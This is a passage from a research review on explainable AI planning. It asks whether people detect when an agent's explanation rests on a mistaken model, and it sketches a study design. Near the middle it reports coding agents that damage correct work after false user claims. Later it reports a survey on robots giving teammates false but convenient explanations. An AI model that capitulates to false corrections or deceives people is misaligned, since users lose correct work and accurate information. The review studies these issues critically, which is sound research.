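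The 131 participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. They chose among 19 goals, each worth points, and the best possible plan was worth 27 points. One group of 65 picked questions from the menu and received answers built from templates. The other 66 could type any question or click on one that the program suggested, and the language model put the planner's answer into ordinary English.

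| | Templates (65 people) | Language model (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Participants who found the best plan | 9 | 10 |
| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Questions asked per person | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The difference in scores is not statistically significant. People in the chat group asked half as many questions, but one question could lead to several requests to the planner. For example, "Can I add any other goal?" made the program check every remaining goal in turn, so their 11.4 questions amounted to almost 42 requests. They also gave significantly higher ratings on two statements about how helpful the explanations were. In *HiBRIDGE*, too, people preferred the group-conversation robot's layered explanations but did not do measurably better with them.

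In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to find better plans (a correlation of 0.33, or about 11% of the variation in scores). The template group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues infer that the chat interface may suit people who engage with it, but participants decided how much to ask, so the caution about Roomie's 37 persistent questioners applies here too.

Even with a chat window, people took about 62% of their questions from the program's suggestions instead of writing their own, and half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer. This makes Roomie's prepared questions look less artificial, since a designer who wants people to ask anything may have to offer examples. But people are then likely to ask what the designer thought of, and a designer who trusts the planner may not think to suggest "Are you sure the match is in the evening?"

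Participants could have done little with the answer anyway, because the software keeps the available actions and the starting situation fixed while the user plans. A parent who knew that the match had moved to the afternoon could have typed this into the chat, but the planner would have kept using the old time.

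## Systems that let the person correct the agent

A planner needs to be able to change its own model when a parent knows that the match has moved to the afternoon, or when a supervisor has just walked through route A. In DR-Arg, the supervisor can win the argument about the scanner without changing the robot's map. Other designs let the person correct the agent's model, but few have been tested with participants.

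### When neither side is assumed to be right

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that either the person or the robot starts with the correct model. When the two misunderstand each other, a language model looks for the missing fact about the task that caused the misunderstanding and decides which of them lacks it. The fact can then pass from the person to the robot or from the robot to the person.

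The proposed score for the result is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one description into another. The distance between the two models measures agreement, and the distance from each model to the correct one measures accuracy. In the three-route example, suppose the robot is wrong about A, which is actually clear, but right about everything else. The supervisor is then right about A and wrong about B, C and the storeroom.

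| | Between the two maps | Robot's map to the building | Supervisor's map to the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| She adopts the robot's map | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The robot adopts her map | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Each corrects the other's errors | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three outcomes have the same agreement score, so only the accuracy scores show whether the side that changed its position should have done so. Ordinary model reconciliation has no equivalent of the accuracy score.

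The experiment that Moorman and colleagues propose would not use this advantage. It involves a dinner party, and the person and the robot would both start with correct but incomplete information. If, say, only the person knows that a guest is vegetarian and only the robot knows that the oven is broken, each can safely adopt what the other adds. The language model only has to identify which facts each side lacks. Its task is much harder when one side may hold false beliefs. "A is blocked" is on the robot's map but not on the supervisor's, which could mean that she lacks a fact or that the robot has a false one, and comparing the maps won't show which. The researchers do not appear to have published any results since.

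### A robot that accepts a rebuttal

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a working system for people with severe motor impairments who use a wheelchair with a robotic arm. The user steers the arm while the robot offers actions it considers possible. If an action is missing, the user can ask why, and the robot explains why it can't do that action rather than why a whole plan is the best one.

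The researchers distinguish four ways the user may expect more of the robot than its models contain, and a fifth case in which there is no real difference.

| Divergence | Example | Can the user correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't know this kind of object | It has never learned what a pineapple is | No, this takes an expert |
| It knows the kind but has not located one here | It has no purple mug in its model of the room | Yes |
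| It has not learned the action | It cannot cut an apple | No, this takes an expert |
| A condition for the action is not met in its model | It cannot pour because it doesn't believe it is holding the thermos | Yes |
| False divergence: the action is available after all | It can grasp the apple | Yes, if the object turns out to be missing from its model |

A language model extracts the action and object from the question and searches the robot's records in a fixed order to find the right explanation. It first checks whether the robot knows the kind of object, whether the action is already available, and whether the object is in the robot's model of the room. It then looks through the blocked actions for an unmet condition. If it finds none, the robot says it has not learned the action.

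The user can accept the explanation or dispute it. When the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user might answer, "But the drawer is actually closed!" The robot then overwrites its model and offers the action. If the dispute is about a missing object, a model that can interpret images first looks for it in the camera picture and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If it still can't find the object, the robot adds it without visual confirmation, and the user guides the arm towards the object to show where it is.

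The experimenters themselves played the user in two demonstrations on the real robot. Besch and colleagues also tested parts of the system on a simulated copy, running each of 40 short episodes three times.

| Part tested | Episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining whether an object is in the robot's model | 13 | 100% |
| Explaining an unmet condition | 11 | 78.79% |
| Suggesting a move to find a missing object | 16 | 78.12% |

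One of the researchers and a language model each graded the answers, and the accuracy is the average of their grades. The same model had produced the answers, but its grades agreed closely with the researcher's (Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Many of the errors about unmet conditions came from odd names in the robot's records. For example, a kitchen cabinet appeared under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes interpreted as a bag. After the researchers added a dictionary of such terms, accuracy rose to 92.42%, a gain of four or five of 33 conversations. Accuracy may be lower in another kitchen, because they found the problem by inspecting failures in these same 11 episodes.

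None of the 40 episodes tested what happens when the robot overwrites a condition because the user disputes it. That step appears only in the demonstrations, where the people making the corrections knew how the system worked. Besch and colleagues leave a user study to later work, so it is still unknown whether users would notice the robot's mistake and phrase a correction the robot could use.

*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) formalizes such corrections. If a plan would work in the real world but a false belief β keeps the agent from knowing this, the explanation is the smallest replacement that fixes the problem. The agent's beliefs B become (B \ {β}) ∪ {α}, where α is a true fact supplied by the user. For the supervisor, β is "A is blocked" and α is "A is clear". This correction changes the agent's beliefs, whereas the set E changes only the model attributed to the person.

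### Arguing until both sides agree

An earlier study did pair participants with a robot they could persuade. In *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making* (Azhar and Sklar, 2016), 60 people played a treasure hunt in which a robot searched an arena the players could not see. Each person worked with two robots, one that obeyed commands and one that had to reach agreement with the person about which rooms to visit, in what order, and whether its pictures showed a treasure.

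When the second robot held a belief that conflicted with what it thought the person believed, either side could try to persuade the other with reasons. The robot updated its beliefs at the end of the dialogue. Teams that shared decisions performed significantly better, and participants preferred sharing decisions.

The improvement may owe more to the robot's planning than to the arguments. The robot that shared decisions made its own travel plan and brought it to the discussion, while people commanding the other robot had to choose the rooms and their order from a map. A fairer comparison would have given the second group the same suggested plan without the dialogue. Azhar and Sklar leave the detailed analysis of the dialogues to another paper, and the overall scores don't show how often the robot gave way or whether it was right to do so.

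### Finding mistakes in a planning model

People who write planning models want explanations for a different reason, because the error they are looking for is often their own. *D3WA+* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for chatbot designers. The designer lists the chatbot's actions, with their conditions and possible outcomes, and a planner assembles the conversations. If the designer forgets an outcome, the planner may find no conversation that reaches the goal. The original version of the tool reported only that there was no solution.

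D3WA+ helps her find the cause in several ways:

- It removes as many details as it can while the problem remains unsolvable, which leaves a much smaller model to inspect.
- It takes a plan that works in a slightly simplified model and shows where that plan fails in the full one.
- It names an intermediate goal that every solution needs but that the current model makes unreachable.

She can also enter a conversation she expected and ask why it isn't possible. The tool points out problems but leaves her to fix them. As Sreedharan and colleagues explain in their later book, the program can't access the model she has in mind, and the aim is to bring the written model closer to it.

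Sreedharan and colleagues tested the tool on three chatbots after deleting parts of their models. The designer would have had to look at 12% to 15% of the car-inspection chatbot's model, and less than 3% of the model for the largest chatbot, which recommended credit cards. Finding the reduced model took between 9 seconds and 18 minutes. The researchers also tried to repair three faulty versions of the car-inspection model themselves. They repaired two, and fixed two problems in the third before the program ran out of time.

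No chatbot designers took part, and the researchers left testing with designers to future work. A smaller model is probably easier to debug, but the people who repaired these models had also planted the errors.

In later work, people can correct models that a language model has written. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), users can first read the model in plain language and correct it. They can also suggest a plan of their own, and the program shows them the first step that fails in the model. This second option is useful because users may not think of a missing condition until they see a plan. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) treats the repair as an explanation, because a change that would make a failed plan work also indicates why it failed.

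People have searched for planted errors in planning models with help from an editor, but not from explanations. In *Planning in the Wild* (2015), eight participants who were new to planning had six minutes to find as many of the 17 errors in a 54-line model as they could. The task tested syntax highlighting, which colors each part of the code by its function. *MyPDDL* (2020), a later paper on the same tools, reports that participants noted the line of each error and corrected it if they knew how. A similar task could test D3WA+ by giving its explanations to half of the participants.

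### When the person is wrong

A system that changes its model on request will also adopt the person's mistakes. If the supervisor confuses corridor A with another and tells the robot that A is clear, the robot will drive into the rubble. The designs handle this problem differently.

| Design | What happens to a false correction |
|---|---|
| Moorman and colleagues | The language model might reject it, but their proposed experiment contains no false beliefs |
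| Besch and colleagues, unmet condition | The robot overwrites its model |
| Besch and colleagues, missing object | The robot checks the camera picture, but can add the object even without a match |
| Belle | It cannot occur, because the user's knowledge stands in for the truth |
| Azhar and Sklar | The robot can argue back, but assumes that the person tells the truth |
| D3WA+ | The designer's intentions are the standard, and the tool shows her what follows from the model she wrote |

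Deferring to the person is most reasonable in D3WA+, because the designer decides how her chatbot should behave. It is also fairly reasonable for the wheelchair, whose user can usually see the drawer and guides the arm herself. Even an honest person can misread a picture, and Azhar and Sklar acknowledge that their assumption limits the system's real-world use.

A language model that judges the person's correction, as in the proposal by Moorman and colleagues, may accept it too easily. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested this with software agents that had correct work in front of them and were then falsely told that the work had caused a problem. The agents could not check this claim, so they should have kept the work and asked for evidence. The worst of the 14 recent models tested damaged correct work in 60.06% of runs. Stronger models often did so even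 after finding the evidence that supported the work. These agents maintained software and did not explain plans, but a robot that relies on a similar model to judge corrections could have the same weakness.

Making the model defer less to users may not be a good remedy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that the internal components behind this deference also help models revise their answers in light of other new information. They warn that reducing it could therefore make models worse at accepting valid corrections.

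An agent can also check a correction before deciding whether to accept it. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that can accept a correction, reject it, inspect the place in question or ask the speaker. Suppose the correction is true with probability p, and the loss is a for accepting a false correction and r for rejecting a true one. Accepting then has an expected loss of (1 − p)a, and rejecting has an expected loss of pr. The agent inspects if doing so has a lower loss than accepting, rejecting or asking.

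In one example, a simulated speaker claims that a saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. With p = 0.5 and a = r = 1, accepting and rejecting each have an expected cost of 0.5, while asking costs 0.25 and looking costs 0.10. The agent opens the cabinet, finds a bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method in text-based household tasks with matched true and false corrections, but without human participants. Inspection always gave the right answer because the simulation lists everything in an opened cabinet. A version that also used knowledge of where objects are usually kept needed less checking and asking, but made four errors in 340 cases and another four in a second set of 308.

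These corrections all came before the agent had looked anywhere, so it had no observations that could be wrong. If a correction contradicts the agent's observations, the program rejects the correction without checking again. Cheng and colleagues treat observations as certain and do not test unreliable sensors. If a faulty scanner had reported rubble in A, a robot following this rule would reject the supervisor's correct report, even though a second look down the corridor could have shown that the supervisor was right.

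## Whether the studies could have shown that the agent was mistaken

Suppose the robot's scanner misread route A as blocked when it is open, and the rest of the robot's map is right. The robot still takes route C, and its minimal explanation is still "C is clear, A is blocked and B is blocked", because the program works from the robot's map and the map it attributes to the supervisor, and neither has changed.

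W denotes a correct description of the building. Route C is still the shortest on the robot's map and on the supervisor's updated map, so the explanation meets the formal definition, which doesn't include W. In the building, however, C(π, W) = 8 and C⋆(W) = 4, so the robot walks twice as far as it needs to.

In the rescue game, Chakraborti and colleagues would have given a player 50 points for answering "optimal" after this explanation. A player who knew that A was open and answered "workable" would have been right about the building but lost 20 points. After the plan-only explanation, "C is clear", that player's answer would have matched the expected one, but only by accident.

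The minimal explanation even reduces the number of errors on the supervisor's map from three (B, C and the storeroom) to two (A and the storeroom). Moorman and colleagues propose to measure accuracy by counting such errors, which would record an improvement even though the map no longer leads her to the best route.

### Three kinds of error

An agent can be wrong about something it states, something it leaves out, or something the person is wrong about too. The table shows each error separately, as the only one on the robot's map. The last row adds route D, which is five steps long and blocked on both maps.

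| Error | What is true of the building | In the minimal explanation? | In the full explanation? | Effect on this trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | A is open | Yes | Yes | 8 steps instead of 4 |
| Left out | The storeroom is open | No | Yes | None |
| Shared | D is open | No | No | 8 steps instead of 5 |

When the agent states something false, the model it attributes to the supervisor is usually right about it. If a corridor can only be open or blocked, and the two maps disagree, one of them must be correct. So a robot that falsely says "A is blocked" is asking the supervisor to give up a true belief, provided it has judged her beliefs correctly. This doesn't hold for costs, where both models can contain a wrong number. The supervisor may also be right only by luck. If she believes that A is open because it was open on the old blueprint, she has no good reason to disbelieve a robot that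 has just scanned it.

An error about the storeroom does no harm until somebody sends the robot there. The minimal explanation leaves the error out, so the supervisor doesn't adopt it but has no chance to correct it either. A study can test whether an omission matters by giving people a new task that depends on the omitted information. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), participants read why one plan was infeasible and then judged whether a different plan was feasible, with a bonus for the right answer. The comparison method explained only the first failure in the original plan, but participants needed to know about another failure to answer correctly. The omitted information in that study was true, but an omitted error could matter just as much for the next plan.

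In search and rescue, the robot and the commander can share errors because they start from the same blueprint. If the blueprint is wrong about a corridor that the robot hasn't reached, both of them are wrong, and even a full explanation won't mention it. Such an error can be exposed when the robot doesn't know which of several maps the commander has in mind. Sreedharan and colleagues have the robot look for an explanation that works for all of them. If the robot believes the corridor is blocked but one of those maps shows it open, the robot has to tell her that it is blocked, and she can then object.

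All three cases assume that the explanation reports the agent's model accurately, which isn't guaranteed when a language model writes the explanation. In a preliminary test by Besch and colleagues, the language model concluded that a "greenish mug" was in the robot's model of the room because a green apple was there. A user who notices such an error can't tell whether it came from the robot's model of the room or from the language model's interpretation of the robot's records.

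### Four tests for a study

To show whether people notice a mistaken agent, a study has to pass four tests:

1. The agent was sometimes wrong about something its explanation stated.
2. Participants had evidence of the error that didn't come from the agent.
3. They could say that the agent was wrong.
4. The scoring rewarded them for saying so when it was true.

If participants have no evidence of their own, they can only guess when to object. If they have no way to object, the researchers can't tell who noticed the agent's error. And if the researchers score answers against the agent's model, a participant who notices an error has a reason not to report it.

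*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) comes close to passing all four tests, but with a different kind of mistake. Each participant received a preference, in the form of costs to apply to a plan, and judged whether a robot's plan was in line with it. The preference gave participants evidence that didn't depend on the robot. They could answer that the plan didn't fit, and the researchers scored their correctness and confidence. A control group of 49 people received no explanations, and another 50 people did. But the mistake participants could detect was planning for the wrong preference, which a robot can do even if everything it believes about the building is true.

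In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), participants could accept or reject the plans of two planners and later saw what the plans led to. For a third planner, they only rated their trust before receiving an explanation, and they did not see the consequences. Participants therefore never received an explanation and saw the outcome for the same planner.

A participant may also see signs of a mistake that the agent hasn't made. In Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues' *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2024), the app showed Roomie as connected although Roomie said it was offline. A participant could reasonably have concluded that Roomie was wrong, but would have lost a mark for that answer in the final test. The marking was fair because Roomie was right in the story, but the study could only detect participants who doubted a correct robot.

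The table applies the four tests to the main studies covered so far and to two of the neighbouring ones.

| Study | Was the agent wrong? | Independent evidence? | Could people say so? | Did the score reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues, Study 1 | No, participants had the true map | No | In written comments | No score |
| Chakraborti and colleagues, Study 2 | No | No | Only by passing | No |
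| Kumar and colleagues, deliveries | No, the user's description was wrong | No | No | No |
| Sreedharan, Hernandez and colleagues, warehouse | No | No | By calling a move inexplicable | No score |
| Vasileiou and Yeoh, unfamiliar terms | No | No | Only through low ratings | No score |
| Zakershahrak and colleagues, nuclear plant | No | No | No | No |
| Zakershahrak and colleagues, Mars rover | In its actions, not its explanations | The actions themselves | Yes | No, but missing the errors led to exclusion |
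| Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, damaged building | No | No | No | No |
| Vasileiou and colleagues, everyday beliefs | No | No | Yes, but the coding had no category for it | No score |
| Vasileiou and colleagues, Roomie | No | Only misleading signs | Through prepared objections | No, doubt could cost marks |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues, carrying a table | No | No | By refusing to adapt | No |
| Azhar and Sklar, treasure hunt | Possibly | The robot's pictures | Yes | Perhaps, through the team's results |
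| Fouilhé and colleagues, family afternoon | No | No | In the chat, without effect | No |
| *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* | No | No | No | No |
| *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* | Probably, about preferences | The given preference | Yes | Yes |

The treasure hunt meets more of the conditions than any other study of explanations about the world. But its overall results don't show how often people noticed the robot's mistakes, and the arguments were not model-reconciliation explanations.

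The agent was right in most of these studies partly because the underlying methods assume that it is. In their work on uncertain beliefs, Vasileiou and colleagues assume that the agent's knowledge base encodes "the ground truth of the domain", so by definition the agent cannot be mistaken. Kumar and colleagues build a similar assumption into their displays. Their list of what a display should show includes wrong or missing conditions, effects, actions, starting facts and goals in the user's model. One version marks wrong conditions and effects in red and missing ones in yellow, but it has no color for an error in the agent's model.

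The experiment that Moorman and colleagues propose also rules out a mistaken agent by definition. They define the correct model as the union of the facts initially given to the robot and the person, so none of the robot's initial beliefs can be false.

### The 400-point penalty

In their second study, Chakraborti and colleagues came closest to suggesting that the agent could be mistaken when they warned players that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan. A planner that works correctly only proposes plans that are possible on its own map, so players who took the warning seriously had to suspect that the robot's map was wrong or its planner faulty. But none of the plans was impossible. The researchers explain that they gave the warning to stop players from taking chances with plans they didn't understand.

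The penalty was large enough to affect a careful player's choices. Suppose she is sure that the plan is optimal if it works at all, but fears with probability r that it is impossible. By answering "optimal", she can expect to earn

50(1 − r) − 400r = 50 − 450r

points. Passing earns nothing, so she should pass once r exceeds 50/450 = 1/9, or about 11%. A player who can't decide between "optimal" and "workable" has less to gain and should pass once r exceeds 15/415, or about 3.6%.

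An even smaller fear that the plan is impossible could make an explanation seem worth requesting. If the first player thinks an explanation would reveal that a plan is impossible, she can spend 5 points on one and pass if it does. Her expected score is then 50(1 − r) − 5, which is higher than 50 − 450r if r exceeds 1/80, or 1.25%. This may be one reason players requested explanations for about a third of the plans that already looked optimal on their own maps.

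The explanation couldn't have given her that protection, because it came from the robot's map, on which the plan always worked. Every type of explanation left the plan looking possible on the player's map. Suppose there is rubble in route C that the scanner has missed, and the supervisor's map correctly shows C as blocked. She gives up 5 points for the explanation "C is clear", which removes the only sign of danger she had.

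Players also couldn't report that a plan wouldn't work, because they could only answer "optimal" or "workable", or pass. The chart of results shows how often players passed after an explanation, but a pass could mean that the player didn't believe the robot or that she couldn't work out the answer. Even if the robot had proposed an impossible plan, a player who spotted it would have avoided the penalty but earned nothing.

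### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

People who accept every explanation make no mistakes as long as the agent is always right. To measure whether they can tell true explanations from false ones, researchers need to know how they respond to both. A hit is an objection to an explanation that contains a false statement, and a false alarm is an objection to a true one. The usual measure of sensitivity is

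d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% has a z of 0, 60% has a z of about 0.25, and 20% has a z of about −0.84. Someone with 60% hits and 20% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 1.1. Someone who objects to 60% of false explanations and 60% of true ones has a d′ of 0, because her objections don't depend on whether the agent is right.

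| Listener | Objects to false explanations | Objects to true explanations | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly discerning | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Equally discerning but more suspicious | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| Objects at random | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Trusting and discerning | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |
| Gullible | 5% | 5% | 0 |

The first two listeners differ only in how much suspicion they need before they object. A person who becomes more suspicious can catch more errors without getting better at telling true explanations from false ones, but she also rejects more true explanations. Measuring how well she tells them apart therefore requires both rates.

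A study without mistaken-agent trials has no false explanations for people to object to, so the hit rate is undefined. Researchers can measure only how often people object to true explanations. The trusting and discerning listener and the gullible one each do so 5% of the time, so the study can't distinguish them, though a robot's designer would want to know which one is supervising the robot.

The scoring of the rescue game even favored gullibility. A player who bought and believed every explanation could still earn the top bonus, but a player who doubted a single complete explanation and answered "workable" would lose it. Chakraborti and colleagues also report that most participants strongly agreed their trust had grown during the game. That trust was well placed, because the robot never misled them, but people who believe everything would have given the same answer.

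The Mars rover experiment by Zakershahrak and colleagues used a plan with two planted faulty actions, so the researchers could have calculated both a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. But they excluded the participants who failed to identify those two actions, which makes the hit rate among the rest 100%. If the average number of objections includes the two planted actions, the false-alarm rate on the other 28 actions was about 11% for well-timed explanations, 19% for a minimal explanation given all at once and 24% for one divided at random. Well-timed explanations seem to have reduced false alarms, but we would need the excluded participants' data to know whether they also reduced hits. Even the full data wouldn't show whether people notice a false statement in an explanation, because the planted faults were in the plan.

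### Approving of a false explanation

One survey did ask people about false explanations. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, described an imaginary rescue mission in an earthquake-damaged building to 147 people on Mechanical Turk. One group of 49 imagined having a human teammate, another group of 48 imagined having a robot teammate, and the remaining 50 judged how a robot should treat its human teammate.

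In the relevant scenario, one teammate is taking a roundabout path and the other wants to know why. The obvious path leads through a door on the left, but rubble blocks the way in several places, and a true explanation works only if it mentions all of them. Communication is limited, and it would be quicker to say that the door itself is blocked, which is false but would satisfy the teammate. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether it was fine to give the false explanation.

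Responses leaned towards approval of lying to the teammate. Approval was highest, at about 60%, among participants with a robot teammate. The researchers then asked participants to suppose that the teammate would probably find out from a replay. Approval persisted among those with a robot teammate but disappeared in the other two groups. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that participants didn't care whether a robot received false information.

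Participants were more positive about an explanation that was true but hadn't been used in the planning, which was that the left and right parts of the building weren't connected in the upper area. In the group with a human teammate, more than half approved and only 15% objected. Support was about 10 percentage points higher when the robot gave the explanation and 20 points higher when the robot received it.

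With about 50 people in each group, a 10-point difference between these figures could easily be due to chance. The statement about the false explanation also included the argument that the explanation achieved its purpose more effectively, which may have encouraged people to agree. Across all the survey's scenarios, opinions clustered at both ends of the scale, so the average doesn't show how much people disagreed. In their later book, Sreedharan and colleagues leave open whether people want AI agents to tell white lies.

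The survey can't show whether people would notice a false explanation, because the researchers told them which statement was false. Nobody had to work out from a map, a memory or a second report that the door was passable. Participants either lied to a teammate or judged a robot that lied to someone else, so they never imagined being deceived themselves. Their views on whether white lies are acceptable don't show how well they would spot one.

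A white lie also differs from a scanner error in what the speaker knows. The robot that lies about the door knows about the rubble, so its plan is still sound and the listener is wrong only about the reason for it. If the robot misreads route A, however, it believes its own explanation, and the plan is worse than the robot thinks. Someone who approves of the lie because it helps the team has no similar reason to approve of the mistake.

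### What the studies set out to test

The lack of mistaken agents is understandable, because the researchers wanted to know whether explanations convey the agent's reasons, and for that purpose the agent's model is the right answer key. A player who called a plan optimal after a minimal explanation had understood what the robot believed, whether or not the robot was right. Chakraborti and colleagues draw a slightly broader conclusion, calling the explanations a viable way to convey "the correctness and optimality of plans". Their study supports this for correctness and optimality on the robot's map.

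Their scenario also gives the commander good reason to believe the robot. She is outside the building with a map from before the disaster, and the robot is inside. Suppose her old map is wrong about one corridor in four and the robot's scanner about one in twenty, and that their errors are independent. If they disagree about a corridor, the probability that the robot is the one in error is

(0.05 × 0.75) / (0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.25) ≈ 0.14.

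A user who has only an old map should usually believe the robot. But if she walked down the corridor ten minutes ago and would be wrong about it only one time in a hundred, the probability that the robot is wrong rises to about 0.84. She should then dispute the same explanation that she should accept when she has only the map. The participants in the rescue game only ever had an old map.

An explanation may also help someone discover that the agent is wrong. Without one, the supervisor sees only that the robot is taking a long route, but if the robot says that A is blocked, she knows which fact to check. Besch and colleagues argue similarly that if a robot assisting someone at home wrongly believes that an appliance is open, explaining this belief lets the user see why the task failed and correct the robot. They add that earlier model-reconciliation methods could explain a mistaken belief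 but gave the person no way to correct it.

An explanation could just as well persuade the supervisor to doubt what she saw. Besch and colleagues suggest a user study to test whether people find their system helpful, trust it more and work better with it. Higher trust would be a good result only if users kept looking for the robot's mistakes and still caught them.

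## How to design a study that includes a mistaken agent

Chakraborti and colleagues' search-and-rescue game would need only a few changes to pass all four tests. Players would still judge the robot's plans with an old map, but some of the robot's explanations would be false. Some players would have evidence against those false explanations, and players would score higher for justified objections.

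### The mission

In the three-route example, each step takes one minute. The player's map shows A and B as clear and C as blocked. The robot's map shows B as blocked, C as clear, and a pile of rubble in A that takes 10 minutes to remove. On the robot's map, going through A would take 14 minutes, so the robot chooses C, which takes 8.

The two sides disagree about the rubble in A. The game uses clearing times, not just open and blocked corridors, so that both sides can be wrong. In the building itself, A may contain ten minutes' worth of rubble, none, or six minutes' worth. Both maps are wrong if it contains six.

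The player can respond in four ways:

- She accepts the plan.
- She asks for evidence. This brings a new photograph of one place and takes two minutes, and then she decides.
- She disputes a named fact without saying what is true, and the robot spends two minutes checking it.
- She corrects the fact by giving a clearing time, which the robot adopts at once.

A player who only has doubts about A shouldn't have to claim that the robot is wrong. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), people who declined to use an AI system's verdict could likewise say either that it was incorrect or that they needed more information. Disputing and correcting also need separate buttons, because a player may see that a pile is smaller than the robot says without knowing how long it takes to clear.

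The table gives the length of the trip in minutes, assuming that players read any new photograph correctly.

| Rubble in A | Who is right | Accept | Ask or dispute | Tell the robot that A is clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Robot | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| None | Player | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 minutes | Neither | 8 | 10 | 10 |

When neither side is right, the robot's statement is false but C is still the fastest route. A player who disputes the statement loses two minutes, so the score can't depend on travel time alone. The game could credit her with three minutes for disputing a false fact or supplying a true clearing time, and deduct three for supplying a false time. If she has no evidence, and either she or the robot must be right, disputing the statement about A then improves her expected score only when the probability that A is clear exceeds 2/7, or about 29%.

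### Photographs and explanations

Each player would see 20 maps, with photographs of a few places taken in the last five minutes. The instructions would show how long piles of different sizes take to clear.

| Maps | Who is right | Maps with a photograph of the disputed place |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Robot | 9 |
| 2 | Player, about route A | 1 |
| 2 | Neither, about route A | 1 |
| 1 | Player, about the storeroom | 1 |

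The photographs show the truth no matter who is right. They appear on the same proportion of maps where the robot is right (9 of 15) as where it is wrong (3 of 5). Otherwise, players could learn to treat a photograph of the disputed place as a sign that the robot is wrong.

Since an explanation doesn't depend on the building, researchers can give two players the same maps, plan and explanation, and change only the building. If neither player has a photograph of A, their screens are identical until they ask for evidence, so up to that point the detection rate can differ from the false-alarm rate only by chance. Maps without the photograph therefore measure how suspicious players are in general, and maps with it show whether players can use evidence.

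Researchers would randomly assign each player to one of three groups for the whole game. The first group sees only the robot's plan. The second also gets the minimal explanation, which has three statements, and the third instead gets a full explanation with ten. The seven extra statements concern the storeroom and other places that don't affect the route. Players in all groups can click any place on the map to dispute it, so the group without explanations can dispute the same facts as the others.

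Without that group, researchers couldn't tell whether an explanation had exposed an error or hidden it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared people with and without AI suggestions in a tutoring task. On questions the AI got wrong, people without suggestions made significantly fewer errors. In the rescue game, the plan itself is a suggestion, so a fourth group that chooses a route without seeing the plan would show how much the plan misleads people.

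### How often people catch wrong advice

In several recent experiments, people received AI advice that came with explanations but was sometimes wrong. None is a planning study, but they give a rough idea of how many errors players might catch.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person saw 16 advertisements with advice from the language model GPT-5.1, which was wrong for a quarter of the cars. Half of the participants also read the model's reasons. Warren and colleagues asked 208 participants to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Two groups read explanations, and a third saw only the verdict and how certain the system was. All three groups could open two source documents with a click.

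| Task and explanation | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car prices, none | 40.0% | 30.1% | 0.27 |
| Car prices, reasons for the advice | 37.7% | 25.4% | 0.35 |
| Fact-checking, none | 64.5% | 27.2% | 0.98 |
| Fact-checking, reasons for the verdict | 60.5% | 23.9% | 0.98 |
| Fact-checking, reasons for the uncertainty | 67.9% | 28.6% | 1.03 |

The values of d′ are calculated from the reported rates. Explanations made no detectable difference in either experiment to how well people told right advice from wrong, but they did make the car buyers more willing to follow right advice. The fact-checkers were much more discerning than the car buyers, perhaps because they had documents that could settle the question, but the tasks also differed in many other ways. Some people who rejected a verdict may only have wanted more information, so about 64% is probably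 too high an estimate of how often they recognized an error.

Explanations may also lead people to check less. Among the fact-checkers, 83% of those without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received one. The rescue game should likewise require players to click to see its photographs, so that researchers can distinguish players who never looked from those who looked and still believed the robot.

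In the third experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 students answered reasoning questions and then received advice from a language model on five of them. On the last of the five, which the student had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average), the model always recommended the wrong answer. It changed the minds of 42% of students when it could argue for that answer in conversation, but only 17% when it just named the answer. A robot's explanation falls between these two conditions, since it states facts but doesn't argue.

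These results suggest that players with a photograph might catch between a third and two thirds of the robot's errors. The range is wide because two differences have opposite effects. A photograph of an empty corridor is clearer evidence than most of these participants had, which should help players catch errors. But players may trust the robot more than a stranger's advice about a car, because the robot has been in the building.

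### How often the robot should be wrong

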